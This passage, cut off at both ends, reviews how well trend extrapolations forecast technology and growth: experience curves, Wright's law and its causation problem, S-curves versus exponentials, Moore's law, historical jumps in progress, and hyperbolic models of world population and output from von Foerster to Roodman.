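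Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so progress was faster than either past data or expert opinion had indicated. If so, the six technologies are not independent tests, because the same forces could have lowered several costs at once. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts, which covered a wider range of products, were if anything slightly too optimistic, so the result doesn't show that technology forecasts are generally too pessimistic.

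Some expert errors have been very large. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a study of electric trucks, compares battery forecasts with market prices. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts suggested that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but prices reached that level in 2024. Wind experts also underestimated how far costs would fall, though by less. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) found that experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015. This compares two sets of forecasts rather than a forecast with an outcome, but much of the revision came from cost reductions that had already happened.

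Part of the reason may be social. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in prices over ten years, even though solar has already had one. He also warned that scarce materials could eventually stop prices from falling further, a limit that an expert might know about but that a line fitted to past prices would not include.

The battery study recommends experience curves instead, but its own forecast shows how much they depend on production. It finds that battery cost falls by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production has grown by 60% a year. From these trends, it forecasts a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. But a fall from $100 to $27 takes only about four doublings, or six years at 60% annual growth. If that growth continued to 2050, the price would drop below a dollar. The $27 forecast therefore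 makes sense only if growth slows sharply or something stops the price from falling, and a forecaster can't use the experience curve to predict when either will happen.

Experts may be more useful if forecasters ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of its cost. In 2024, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising, then used those ratings to choose a learning rate from comparable technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the resulting cost ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The history of these technologies was already known, so this was an easier test than forecasting in advance.

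### Which causes which?

Wright's law is often taken to mean that people learn by doing, as workers get quicker, managers reorganise the line, and engineers find cheaper designs. If that is right, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it. But causation could also run the other way, with production rising because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

William Nordhaus, the economist who compiled the long record of computing costs, put this objection into a simple model in 2014. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate it as follows. Let a be the yearly rate at which cost falls for reasons unrelated to the product's own production, and d the rate at which demand would grow if the price stayed the same. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.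 If all of these are constant, an analyst who fits Wright's law will find

apparent b = (a + bd)/(aε + d),

where the b on the right is the true effect of experience. Suppose there is no such effect, so b is zero. If a is 0.04, d is 0.08 and ε is 1, the apparent b is 0.04/0.12, or one third. The data would then show cost falling by 21% with each doubling of production, very close to the classic figure for aeroplanes, although nobody had learned anything by producing more.

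This can be badly misleading, as it is for American milk. The estimated b is 2.59, which implies that cost falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative production. But cumulative production grew by less than 1% a year, so a doubling would take about a century. A general improvement in farming of 2% a year, divided by that slow growth, is enough to produce this estimate of b.

The effects of time and cumulative production are hard to separate, even in a regression that includes both, because the two usually rise smoothly together. In Nordhaus's data, adding a time trend changed some estimates of b more than tenfold.

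### Evidence from wartime factories

American munitions production in the Second World War helps separate the effect of production from that of time, because demand depended much more on military needs than on price, and output surged and then fell. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as output dropped, as one would expect if accumulated experience mattered more than the current scale of production.

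Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of wartime data, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs. They estimated the effect of cumulative production with and without a time trend.

| Data | Series | Fall per doubling, no time trend | Fall per doubling, with time trend | Share of cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 152 | 16% | 14% | 33% |
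| Unit costs of munitions | 523 | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 10 | 12% | 7% | 54% |

The version published two years later, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress contributed about equally to falling costs. On this evidence, learning by doing does lower costs, but by less than a simple experience curve implies.

The finding that both experience and time mattered is more secure than the even split between them. The contract prices add little evidence, because neither effect is statistically significant there when the regression includes both, and the effect of experience disappears if each branch of the military has its own time trend. Different assumptions about production before the war could raise the share due to time to about 70%. In the labour data, the time trend is a fall of about 2% a month, far faster than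 ordinary industrial progress. This trend may include new machinery and other effects of mobilisation, in which case it was not independent of wartime demand. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tested whether total war spending explained costs and found no consistent effect, but they had no monthly figures for research and development on each product.

Historians of particular factories disagree too. One study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed. A study of Liberty cargo ships found that investment in equipment explained much of what earlier work had credited to learning. The designs of peacetime products also change more often than those of most wartime products did, so the wartime proportions may not apply to them.

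Even where cost clearly falls as production rises, producers may not be improving. In the space-launch data, cost fell by only about 6% with each doubling of payload within a family of rockets, compared with 21% overall. Terzi and Nicoli found that over the past three decades, customers switching to cheaper rockets had lowered the average cost more than improvements within each family had, so more launches of an old design would not have had the same effect.

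### A line without a mechanism

At the start of a 1962 paper on learning by doing, the economist Kenneth Arrow called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance", according to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*. He added that they give a government nothing to act on. Trend projections can still forecast well, as the hindcasts show, but only while whatever drives the trend continues. Someone who doesn't know what drives it can't tell whether a change in the industry will affect the trend.

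The transistor shows how much a forecast can depend on whether time or production drives the decline in cost. Its cost fell by about 0.50 a year in logarithms, while cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.58 and the estimated b was 0.85, so either time or production fits the record. Extended for twenty years, both give a fall of roughly 22,000-fold. If the growth rate of cumulative production then halves, the forecast is still 22,000-fold if time drives the whole decline, but about 1,800-fold if time and production each drive half, and only about 140-fold if production drives all of it, as in pure Wright's law. The 140-fold fall is far below the 95% band for a random walk with the transistor's volatility, even after allowing for autocorrelation.

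In Kurzweil's feedback equations for computing, price-performance keeps growing exponentially even if the resources devoted to computing stop growing, whereas under Wright's law, progress slows over time if yearly production stays constant. For most of the history of computing, spending and production grew along with performance, so the historical curve fits either account.

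## When do exponential trends bend, and can the bend be seen in advance?

Factories cannot double their output of chips forever, and engineers cannot shrink transistors forever, so any trend that depends on either must eventually end. Theodore Modis, who compiled the milestone lists, turned this into a general objection to Kurzweil in a 2006 review of *The Singularity Is Near* and again in the 2012 chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*. He argues that every real-world exponential is the early part of an S-curve. A new product, for instance, sells faster and faster until most of the people who want it have one.

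Kurzweil and Modis agree that any single technology eventually reaches a ceiling. They disagree about how far away the ceilings are and whether the ceiling of one technology limits the next.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity y approaches its ceiling K:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K).

While y is tiny compared with K, the rate is almost exactly r and the curve is practically exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, the rate has dropped to half of r. If p is the share of the ceiling already reached, the exponential that matches the start of the curve exceeds it by a fraction

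p/(1 − p).

An exponential that matches the early growth of a logistic curve is 1% above it when the logistic curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, 11% above at 10% of the ceiling, 15% above at 13%, and 100% above at 50%. Modis thinks nobody could confuse the two curves once the gap reaches 15%.

With real data, an S-curve and an exponential that differ by 11% could still be confused. That gap is about 0.1 in natural logarithms, less than half the size of a typical yearly shock to the cost of a transistor. On a log plot with a centimetre to each factor of ten, it is half a millimetre. The forecaster also has to fit the exponential to the data, and the fitted line tilts to absorb part of the bend. In Modis's own example, an exponential fits cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does, even though the S-curve had reached about 20% of its ceiling by 1951.

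Waiting for an obvious bend leaves little time to react. In logistic growth toward a ceiling K, the ratio of the growth achieved to the growth remaining, y/(K − y), keeps the doubling time of the early exponential. Going from 10% of the ceiling to 50% multiplies this ratio by nine, which takes 3.2 doubling times, or a little over six years for a technology that doubles every two. A forecaster who extended the exponential for ten doublings from the 10% mark would expect about thousandfold growth and get slightly less than tenfold.

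### Estimating a ceiling

Alain Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how far a fitted ceiling can be from the true one (*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, 1994). If the data covered at least half of the S-curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the uncertainty on the ceiling was below 20%, at a confidence level of 90%. Most forecasters, however, want to know the ceiling long before the curve is halfway there.

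Estimates based on less of the curve can be very unreliable. Modis fitted an S-curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. (He also describes this curve as 23% complete, which can't be right, since 23% of 1.75 trillion is about 400 billion, far more than the world's population.) When he fitted only the data since 1900, he got a different S-curve, which is already flattening.

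The errors also tend to put the ceiling too early and too low. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warned, from 22 years of experience and at least 15,000 fits of his own, that fitting programs place the ceiling as early and as low as their settings allow. To compensate, he fits the data several times with different weights and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He reports other cases in which later data overturned an excellent fit.

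Some S-curve forecasts have done well. Using data up to 1988, Modis predicted that AIDS deaths would level off at 2.3% of all American deaths, with the growth almost complete by 1994. Many other forecasts at the time ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. AIDS deaths leveled off near the share Modis predicted, then fell as better drugs arrived.

The oil forecast did worse. If cumulative production follows an S-curve, yearly output must keep falling after the curve's midpoint. American output fell for most of the period from 1970 to 2008, but then more than doubled by 2019 as shale drilling spread. Modis says his forecasts hold under "natural circumstances", meaning any kind of event that also occurred during the years covered by the data. Oil companies had adopted new drilling methods many times since 1859, so shale drilling seems to count as a natural circumstance.

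### Is there only tenfold growth left?

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis claims that only about tenfold growth remains after the "knee" of a curve. He argues that the knee cannot lie above 13% of the ceiling, because people would notice the bend by then, or much below 10%, because a process that has achieved less than that "cannot possibly have a serious impact on society". These limits allow seven- to tenfold further growth, and his historical examples extend the range to fourteenfold.

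The 13% limit is arithmetically correct, but it only shows that a curve with no visible bend has *at least* sevenfold growth ahead. The only argument against a much larger increase is the other limit, which comes from an analogy with seedlings.

Computer chips are a counterexample. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had about 1.2 million transistors, and personal computers had already changed office work by then. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which Modis used to test his S-curve for chips, had 3.1 billion, or 2,600 times as many. Modis could reply that computers' impact in 1989 was not yet serious, but then "serious" would mean little more than close to the ceiling.

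Modis's forecast for chips can now be tested too. Gordon Moore expected three more generations, each at most a doubling, so Modis inferred that the ceiling was no more than eight times the level at the time. Apple's M3 Max processor, from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, thirty times as many as Poulson and nearly four times the implied ceiling.

Modis also held that the Internet boom was over for the time being. He put the American ceiling at 72% of the population, and expected use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years, with a lull before any further growth. More than 90% of Americans now use the Internet. Worldwide use rose without a lull, reaching about two-thirds of the population by 2024. The forecasts for chips and the Internet were both too low, as one would expect from the bias Modis himself had described.

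### When a new technology takes over

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection by arguing that a new technology takes over before the old one's ceiling stops progress. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years*, Jurvetson likewise argues that although a particular product's growth slows as its market fills, a general capability such as computation, storage or bandwidth keeps growing exponentially across many S-curves.

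Suppose a new kind of hardware takes over every twenty years, and each has a ceiling a hundred times higher than the last. Each S-curve flattens, but the envelope, the line along the top of them all, rises a hundredfold every twenty years, which means it doubles about every three. If successors start to arrive every forty years instead, the envelope doubles about every six years. The long-run slope depends on how much better each successor is and how soon it arrives, and the old technology's curve contains no information about either.

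Modis accepts that S-curves follow one another, but he expects growth to be slow between them and thinks the whole series follows a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. He proposes estimating a technology's position on this larger curve from the lengths of its product life cycles, which should be longest in the middle and shorter towards both ends. Among Microsoft's operating systems, Windows XP had lasted longest and its two successors had shorter lives, so he estimated that Windows was 69% to 80% exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went six years without a successor, longer than XP had, so the life cycles did not keep shrinking.

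The historical data for computing support Kurzweil, at least up to the early 2000s. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure, and again found that progress sped up around the Second World War.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the shape of the growth more formally. They used six series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006, covering data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each both in absolute terms and per dollar or per unit of volume where that applied. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. Their main formula was

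y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero, at which point y is infinite. The fitted λ was negative in all six series, and the data ruled out a constant growth rate in every one.

Nagy and colleagues could not tell from the data which faster-than-exponential curve was right. They also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break, much like Nordhaus's account. The pair scored best in five of the six series, but by margins too small to rule out the other curves. The curves run close together through the historical data but "diverge wildly" when extended. The estimated dates at which the hyperbolas became infinite were too uncertain to be meaningful.

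The record contradicts the idea that computing had begun to level off by the early 2000s, but it doesn't show that growth must keep accelerating. In Kurzweil's own later figures, the growth rate of computing per dollar stopped rising after 2005, which fits two exponentials with a break between them better than his double exponential.

The method would also miss a plateau at the end of a series. Nagy and colleagues kept only the data points that set a new record, which is a sensible way to handle patchy historical data. But when progress stops, there are no new records, so a plateau would add no data points to bend the fitted curve.

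Forecasters can also keep an envelope rising by changing what they measure. American railways grew exponentially for much of the nineteenth century and then levelled off at under 400,000 km of track, while people kept travelling farther by car and aeroplane. In The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly describes such changes as normal. Buyers of digital cameras, for example, wanted more pixels until they had enough, and then began to care about performance in low light. He concludes that Moore's law, "redefined", will never end. This may fairly describe how people's wants change, but a forecast can hardly fail if its measure can be changed afterwards. Kurzweil, however, chose computing per dollar before most of the later data existed, and has largely kept to it.

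### Five trends that changed pace

The table shows how sharply some well-documented trends have changed.

| Quantity | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Doubled every 2.7 years, 1971–2004 | Rose 1.6-fold in total, 2004–2024 |
| Official aircraft speed record | Doubled about every 9 years, 1906–1965 | Rose 6% by 1976, and not at all since |
| Capacity of a memory chip (DRAM) | Doubled every 1.5 years for two decades | Doubled every 2 years from 1998, then once from 2006 to 2010 |
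| Cost of communications | Halved every 79 months until about 1993 | Halved every 12 months afterwards |
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | Halved every 20 months, 2001–2007 | Halved every 5 months to early 2011, then every 26 months to 2022 |

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, ran at about 700 kilohertz in 1971, according to Hackaday's *Exponential growth in linear time* (2015). The fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and the fastest desktop chips reached 6.2 gigahertz in 2024. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2024 chips would have exceeded 500 gigahertz.

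Heat stopped the rise. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

For decades, smaller transistors had less capacitance and worked at lower voltages, so engineers could raise the clock frequency without overheating the chip. Eventually the transistors leaked too much current for the voltage to fall much further, so raising the frequency made the chip hotter.

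Few people drawing curves predicted that clock speeds would stall. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, points out that Kurzweil's 2005 book projected clock speeds up to 2016 from the chip industry's 2002 roadmap, and that actual speeds fell well short. The industry's own experts wrote that roadmap two years before the rise ended. An S-curve would not have helped them either, because a logistic slows gradually over several doubling times, and clock speeds had tripled between 2000 and 2002, just before they stalled.

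Chipmakers used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, and Rieber found that computations per dollar continued to grow exponentially. Kurzweil's emphasis on price-performance therefore held up better than his forecast for clock speed. Extra cores don't fully replace faster clock speeds, though, because they speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them.

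The slowdown in memory chips was easier to see coming, because their growth slowed in stages over more than a decade. The hard disk trend bent because floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, not because the technology had reached a limit. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat for some time. Companies that had planned on ever cheaper storage struggled.

People can also make a trend steeper. Kelly reports that IBM, which dominated the hard disk industry, increased storage density by about 25% a year for 35 years. Once smaller competitors began improving faster, IBM raised its target to 60% a year around 1990, and by the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100% a year. The internet pioneer Larry Roberts attributed the faster fall in communications costs after 1993 to deregulation and optical fibre.

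### The Air Force curve

Aircraft speed is a favourite example for both supporters and critics of long-run curves. In 1953, the US Air Force's research office plotted the speeds of the fastest air vehicles since the Wright brothers. According to Kelly, who cites a book by Damien Broderick, the curve implied that vehicles would reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969. Kelly adds that "none of the technology" for these flights existed in 1953, and concludes that the curve was right when most experts were wrong.

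The Air Force's curve can't have been a simple extension of the aircraft record. The official speed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, doubling about every ten years. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, another four and a half doublings, so a straight line on a semi-log plot would have reached it around 1997. The Air Force needed a steeper curve to get 1957, and Broderick mentions "metacurves" as well as curves. The forecast also had a precedent, since a German V-2 rocket had already climbed to 175 km in 1944. The successful forecast therefore seems to have depended on judging that rockets belonged on the same graph as aeroplanes.

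Growth in the airspeed record slowed abruptly after 1965, with no slowdown beforehand. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s, then by 129 mph a year until 1965. In percentage terms, growth from 1953 to 1965 was slightly faster than in the previous half-century. Over the next eleven years the record rose by only 123 mph, and the Lockheed SR-71's 2,193 mph has stood since 1976. An analyst in 1965 who looked only at the data would have had more reason to forecast acceleration than a plateau.

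It was physically possible for aircraft to exceed this ceiling. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at more than twice the SR-71's speed in 1967. But faster flight was expensive, and missiles and satellites took over some of the work that might have justified it. The top speed of crewed vehicles of any kind has levelled off too, since no crew has travelled appreciably faster than the Apollo astronauts. Nobody developed a successor technology in time to keep the long-run curve rising.

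### DNA sequencing

Exponential trends can also accelerate, as the fall in DNA sequencing costs did. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in late 2007, a fall about as fast as Moore's law. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel. By early 2011 the cost was about $21,000, less than one-eightieth of what the earlier trend implied.

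Someone who extended the new 2007–2011 trend to 2022 would have made a much larger mistake, predicting a cost of a few thousandths of a cent per genome when the actual cost was about $500. The steep fall came from one change in sequencing method, and once laboratories had switched, costs went back to halving roughly every two years.

The biophysicist Rob Carlson, who compiled an early record of these costs, told Kelly that most of the decline he had seen came from parallel processing of samples, new methods and cheaper chemicals, rather than from cheaper computing. He thought an end to Moore's law would have made little difference.

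### Where Moore's law stands

People have announced the end of Moore's law many times. According to Kelly, IBM scientists gave it ten more years in 1978 and again in 1988. Moore once expected it to end when features shrank to 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997. Hackaday declared in 2015 that it had ended around 2005. But from Poulson in 2012 to the M3 Max in 2023, the number of transistors on a leading processor doubled about every 27 months, slightly slower than the rate Moore gave in 1975.

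The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains that digital circuits could keep shrinking for so long because they only have to tell yes from no. He compares this to seeing whether a pile of sand is there, which is still easy after the pile has been halved many times. An aeroplane can't shrink in the same way because it must carry passengers of a fixed size. Even within the chip industry, quantities that had to grow behaved differently. In 1975 Moore extrapolated the trend in the diameter of silicon wafers to show how ridiculous such exercises could be. He got nearly two metres by 2000, but the industry reached only 30 cm.

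Transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area, now grows much more slowly than the number per processor. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, says density increases by about 15% for a typical chip between its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes. These names no longer refer to any physical dimension. At that rate, density takes five generations to double. Designers partly compensate by making chips larger or joining several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, released in 2024, joins two chips to reach 208 billion transistors.

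Larger chips and packages add transistors without making each one cheaper. Cost per transistor falls only if density rises faster than the price of processing a wafer, so a 15% gain in density leaves little room for price increases. Chip plants have also long been getting more expensive. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's 2004 estimate that the cost of a plant doubles every three years.

Whether Moore's law has ended depends on which version of the law is meant. The number of transistors per processor is still growing almost exponentially, but growth in density has clearly slowed. The fall in cost per transistor, which was central to Moore's original argument, is the most doubtful of the three. Further gains in computing per dollar must come increasingly from better chip designs and hardware built for particular tasks.

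### How often do trends jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps like the one in DNA sequencing across 38 trends in about 21 areas, including ship size, bridge spans, explosives, chess programs and superconductors. The researchers searched for inventions with a reputation for sudden progress and offered the public a bounty for suggestions, then looked for measurable quantities with historical data. Because they were trying to find jumps, their results give at most a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

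They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them equal to at least a hundred. Many occurred in records too short or erratic for the jump to mean much. The paper counts only 20 as clear breaks from a well-defined trend, including 14 of a century or more. Ten events caused those 14, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends studied. The most dramatic was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight had risen from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 times that of TNT.

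The size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of schedule if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warship sizes had followed a curve closer to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and by that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. By many measures, no one built a larger ship for forty years.

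Large, clear jumps were rare, which is fairly reassuring for a forecaster. They occurred in about 0.1% of years per trend, which gives a trend about a 4% chance of one over forty years. Trends that had consistently looked linear or exponential were about half as likely to contain a jump of any kind as trends whose shape kept changing. Chess programs, particle accelerators and the capacity of communication lines all progressed without a jump equal to ten years' progress.

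The 4% figure is a rough guide, because the average includes centuries of sparse early data and most of the jumps came after 1800. Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate also makes them almost impossible to detect in fast-moving fields. For a technology that doubles every nineteen months, a hundred-year jump would be an improvement of about ten billion billion times. The fall in sequencing costs put sequencing only about ten years ahead of its earlier trend, and that gain was spread over three years of data, so it would probably not have counted as even one moderate jump.

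Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of these, a change coincided with a jump. The temperature record for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after a new class of ceramics appeared in the 1980s it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. She calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a sudden jump should doubt that growth will continue at its old rate.

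She argues that someone could have forecast at least one of the jumps. Until 1957, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic was by aeroplane, at a few hundred miles an hour. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out at around 7,000 knots to cover that distance. Rockets were slower than this in the early 1950s but were improving faster than aircraft, and as soon as they could cross the ocean, the record had to jump. The aircraft curve contained no sign of this. An analyst would have had to plot the rockets separately, before they could cross the ocean, and work out what speed the crossing required.

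## Can population and output over thousands of years date a future break?

The missile forecast would have needed a second curve, for rockets. People who forecast from world population or output usually have only one curve, but it covers thousands of years and seems to accelerate throughout. Unlike a milestone list, it measures something that people could have counted at the time, but hardly anyone did before about 1800, so most of the early values are later estimates.

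### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula in *Science* that made world population infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They started from a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

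growth rate = a × N^(1/k).

The solution is a hyperbola,

N = K/(T − t)^k,

where t is the calendar year and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. Using 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, they found by least squares that k was 0.990, K was 179 billion and T was 2026.87, which is 13 November. They put the uncertainty on T at 5.5 years.

They also calculated that the date had not moved much. Using population evidence up to their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Such stability would support the formula, but the early figures were modern reconstructions that were unavailable in Charlemagne's time.

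The table compares the formula with estimates later collected by the economist Michael Kremer.

| Year | Formula | Kremer's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 | 95 million | 170 million | +78% |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million | +42% |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million | +17% |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million | +8% |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion | +10% |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion | +8% |
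| 1980 | 3.97 billion | 4.45 billion | +12% |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion | +6% |

The formula missed the original 24 estimates by about 7% on average, so the two datasets evidently differ a good deal in their figures for antiquity. From 1800 to 1990 the formula fit well, though its values were slightly low. Umpleby's 1987 paper in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

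By then the trend had already broken. In Kremer's figures, population growth peaked at 2.0% a year in the 1960s and was 1.8% in the 1980s, below the 2.4% the formula required. The population had started above the curve, so it took years of slower growth to fall below it. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have noticed the break about twenty years late.

The gap then widened quickly. TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026* puts the world's population now at about 8.3 billion, which the formula predicted for 2004. The formula gave 179 billion for a year before the fatal date and 62 trillion for a day before it.

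The trend broke because people began to have fewer children. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate. The United Nations now expects population to peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026).

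The 5.5-year uncertainty was also too small because it allowed for errors in the formula's constants but not in the formula itself. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a date around 2100, with k at 1.17, also fits the data reasonably well.

### Kremer's feedback loop

Von Foerster's group guessed that larger populations grow faster. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives an economic reason. Working out how to make a better plough takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone can use them all.

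Let p be population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land,

output = A × p^α,

where α is less than 1 because each extra worker has less land to farm. Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population rises until income per person falls back to subsistence. Output per person, A × p^(α−1), then stays constant, so

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A)/(1 − α).

If α is two-thirds, for example, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of possible inventors:

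growth rate of A = g × p.

Combining the two gives

growth rate of p = [g/(1 − α)] × p.

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Its solution is a hyperbola, so population becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens if ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate is then proportional to about p^(2/3).

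Kremer's data roughly follow the rule. Population grew by about 0.0045% a year after 10,000 BC, when there were 4 million people, by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, when there were 425 million, and by 2% a year in the 1960s, when there were 3 billion. The growth rate divided by population varies by a factor of about two between these dates, while population varies by a factor of 750. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster growth in technology and population. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the shape of the world curve, though it still needs population estimates for the distant past.

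In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so incomes gradually rise. Once incomes are high enough, further increases lead people to have fewer children, and population growth slows. The same theory can therefore explain both the long acceleration and its end, and Kremer did not forecast an infinite population.

### Hanson's growth phases

The economist Robin Hanson thought history looked more like a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last, than like one smooth curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted such a sequence to world output over two million years. Most of the data came from DeLong (1998), who had estimated past output largely from past population.

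In a sum of exponentials, every phase is present from the beginning, but the fast-growing ones start too small to notice until they catch up with the rest of the economy. Hanson preferred a version that also lets each transition be abrupt or gradual. It has three phases: hunting, in which output doubled every 224,000 years; farming, which took over around 4900 BC and doubled output every 909 years; and industry, which doubled it every 6.3 years. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But Hanson's curve should fit better, because it had eight adjustable constants and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

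Hanson assumed that the next phase would resemble earlier ones and would begin once output had doubled as many times under industry as it did in a previous phase. This gave dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on the version of the model, the way of counting and the phase used for comparison. Three of them, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed. Others were 2032, 2066, 2067, 2072 and 2075. In the preferred model, output in the new phase would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The final version, Hanson (2000), gives a doubling time measured in days, and its abstract claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a phase within the next century.

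That caution is warranted, because there have been only two transitions between economic phases. Hanson added an earlier phase, the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, but acknowledged that it isn't directly comparable. The closeness of the three estimates, which range from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, is weak evidence because they come from only three ratios, one of which compares economic growth with growth in brain size.

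Hanson's models treat modern growth as an ordinary exponential phase, so a few decades without acceleration are not very surprising. In his preferred version, however, the transition to industry is slow and only half complete in 2020, so growth should have kept accelerating. That version implies that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. World output doubled by conventional measures, or rose about 2.3-fold with the allowance for new and better goods used in DeLong's data. Hanson's simpler model, a sum of four exponentials whose last phase has a 15-year doubling time, implies 2.4-fold. The simpler model had also done better when tested on past data. When both were fitted to data up to 1900, it predicted a 35-fold rise in the twentieth century and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. DeLong's figures show a 37-fold rise.

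### Roodman's random hyperbola

David Roodman, who was working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, went back to the hyperbola but added chance. An epidemic that delays the invention of the wheel lowers output for a while, and the smaller economy then grows more slowly, so the shock has lasting effects. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built this into a model that is, informally,

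growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock.

In Roodman's model, world output Y grows at the rate sY^B + δ, where s measures investment and δ allows for depreciation. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the first term by 46%.

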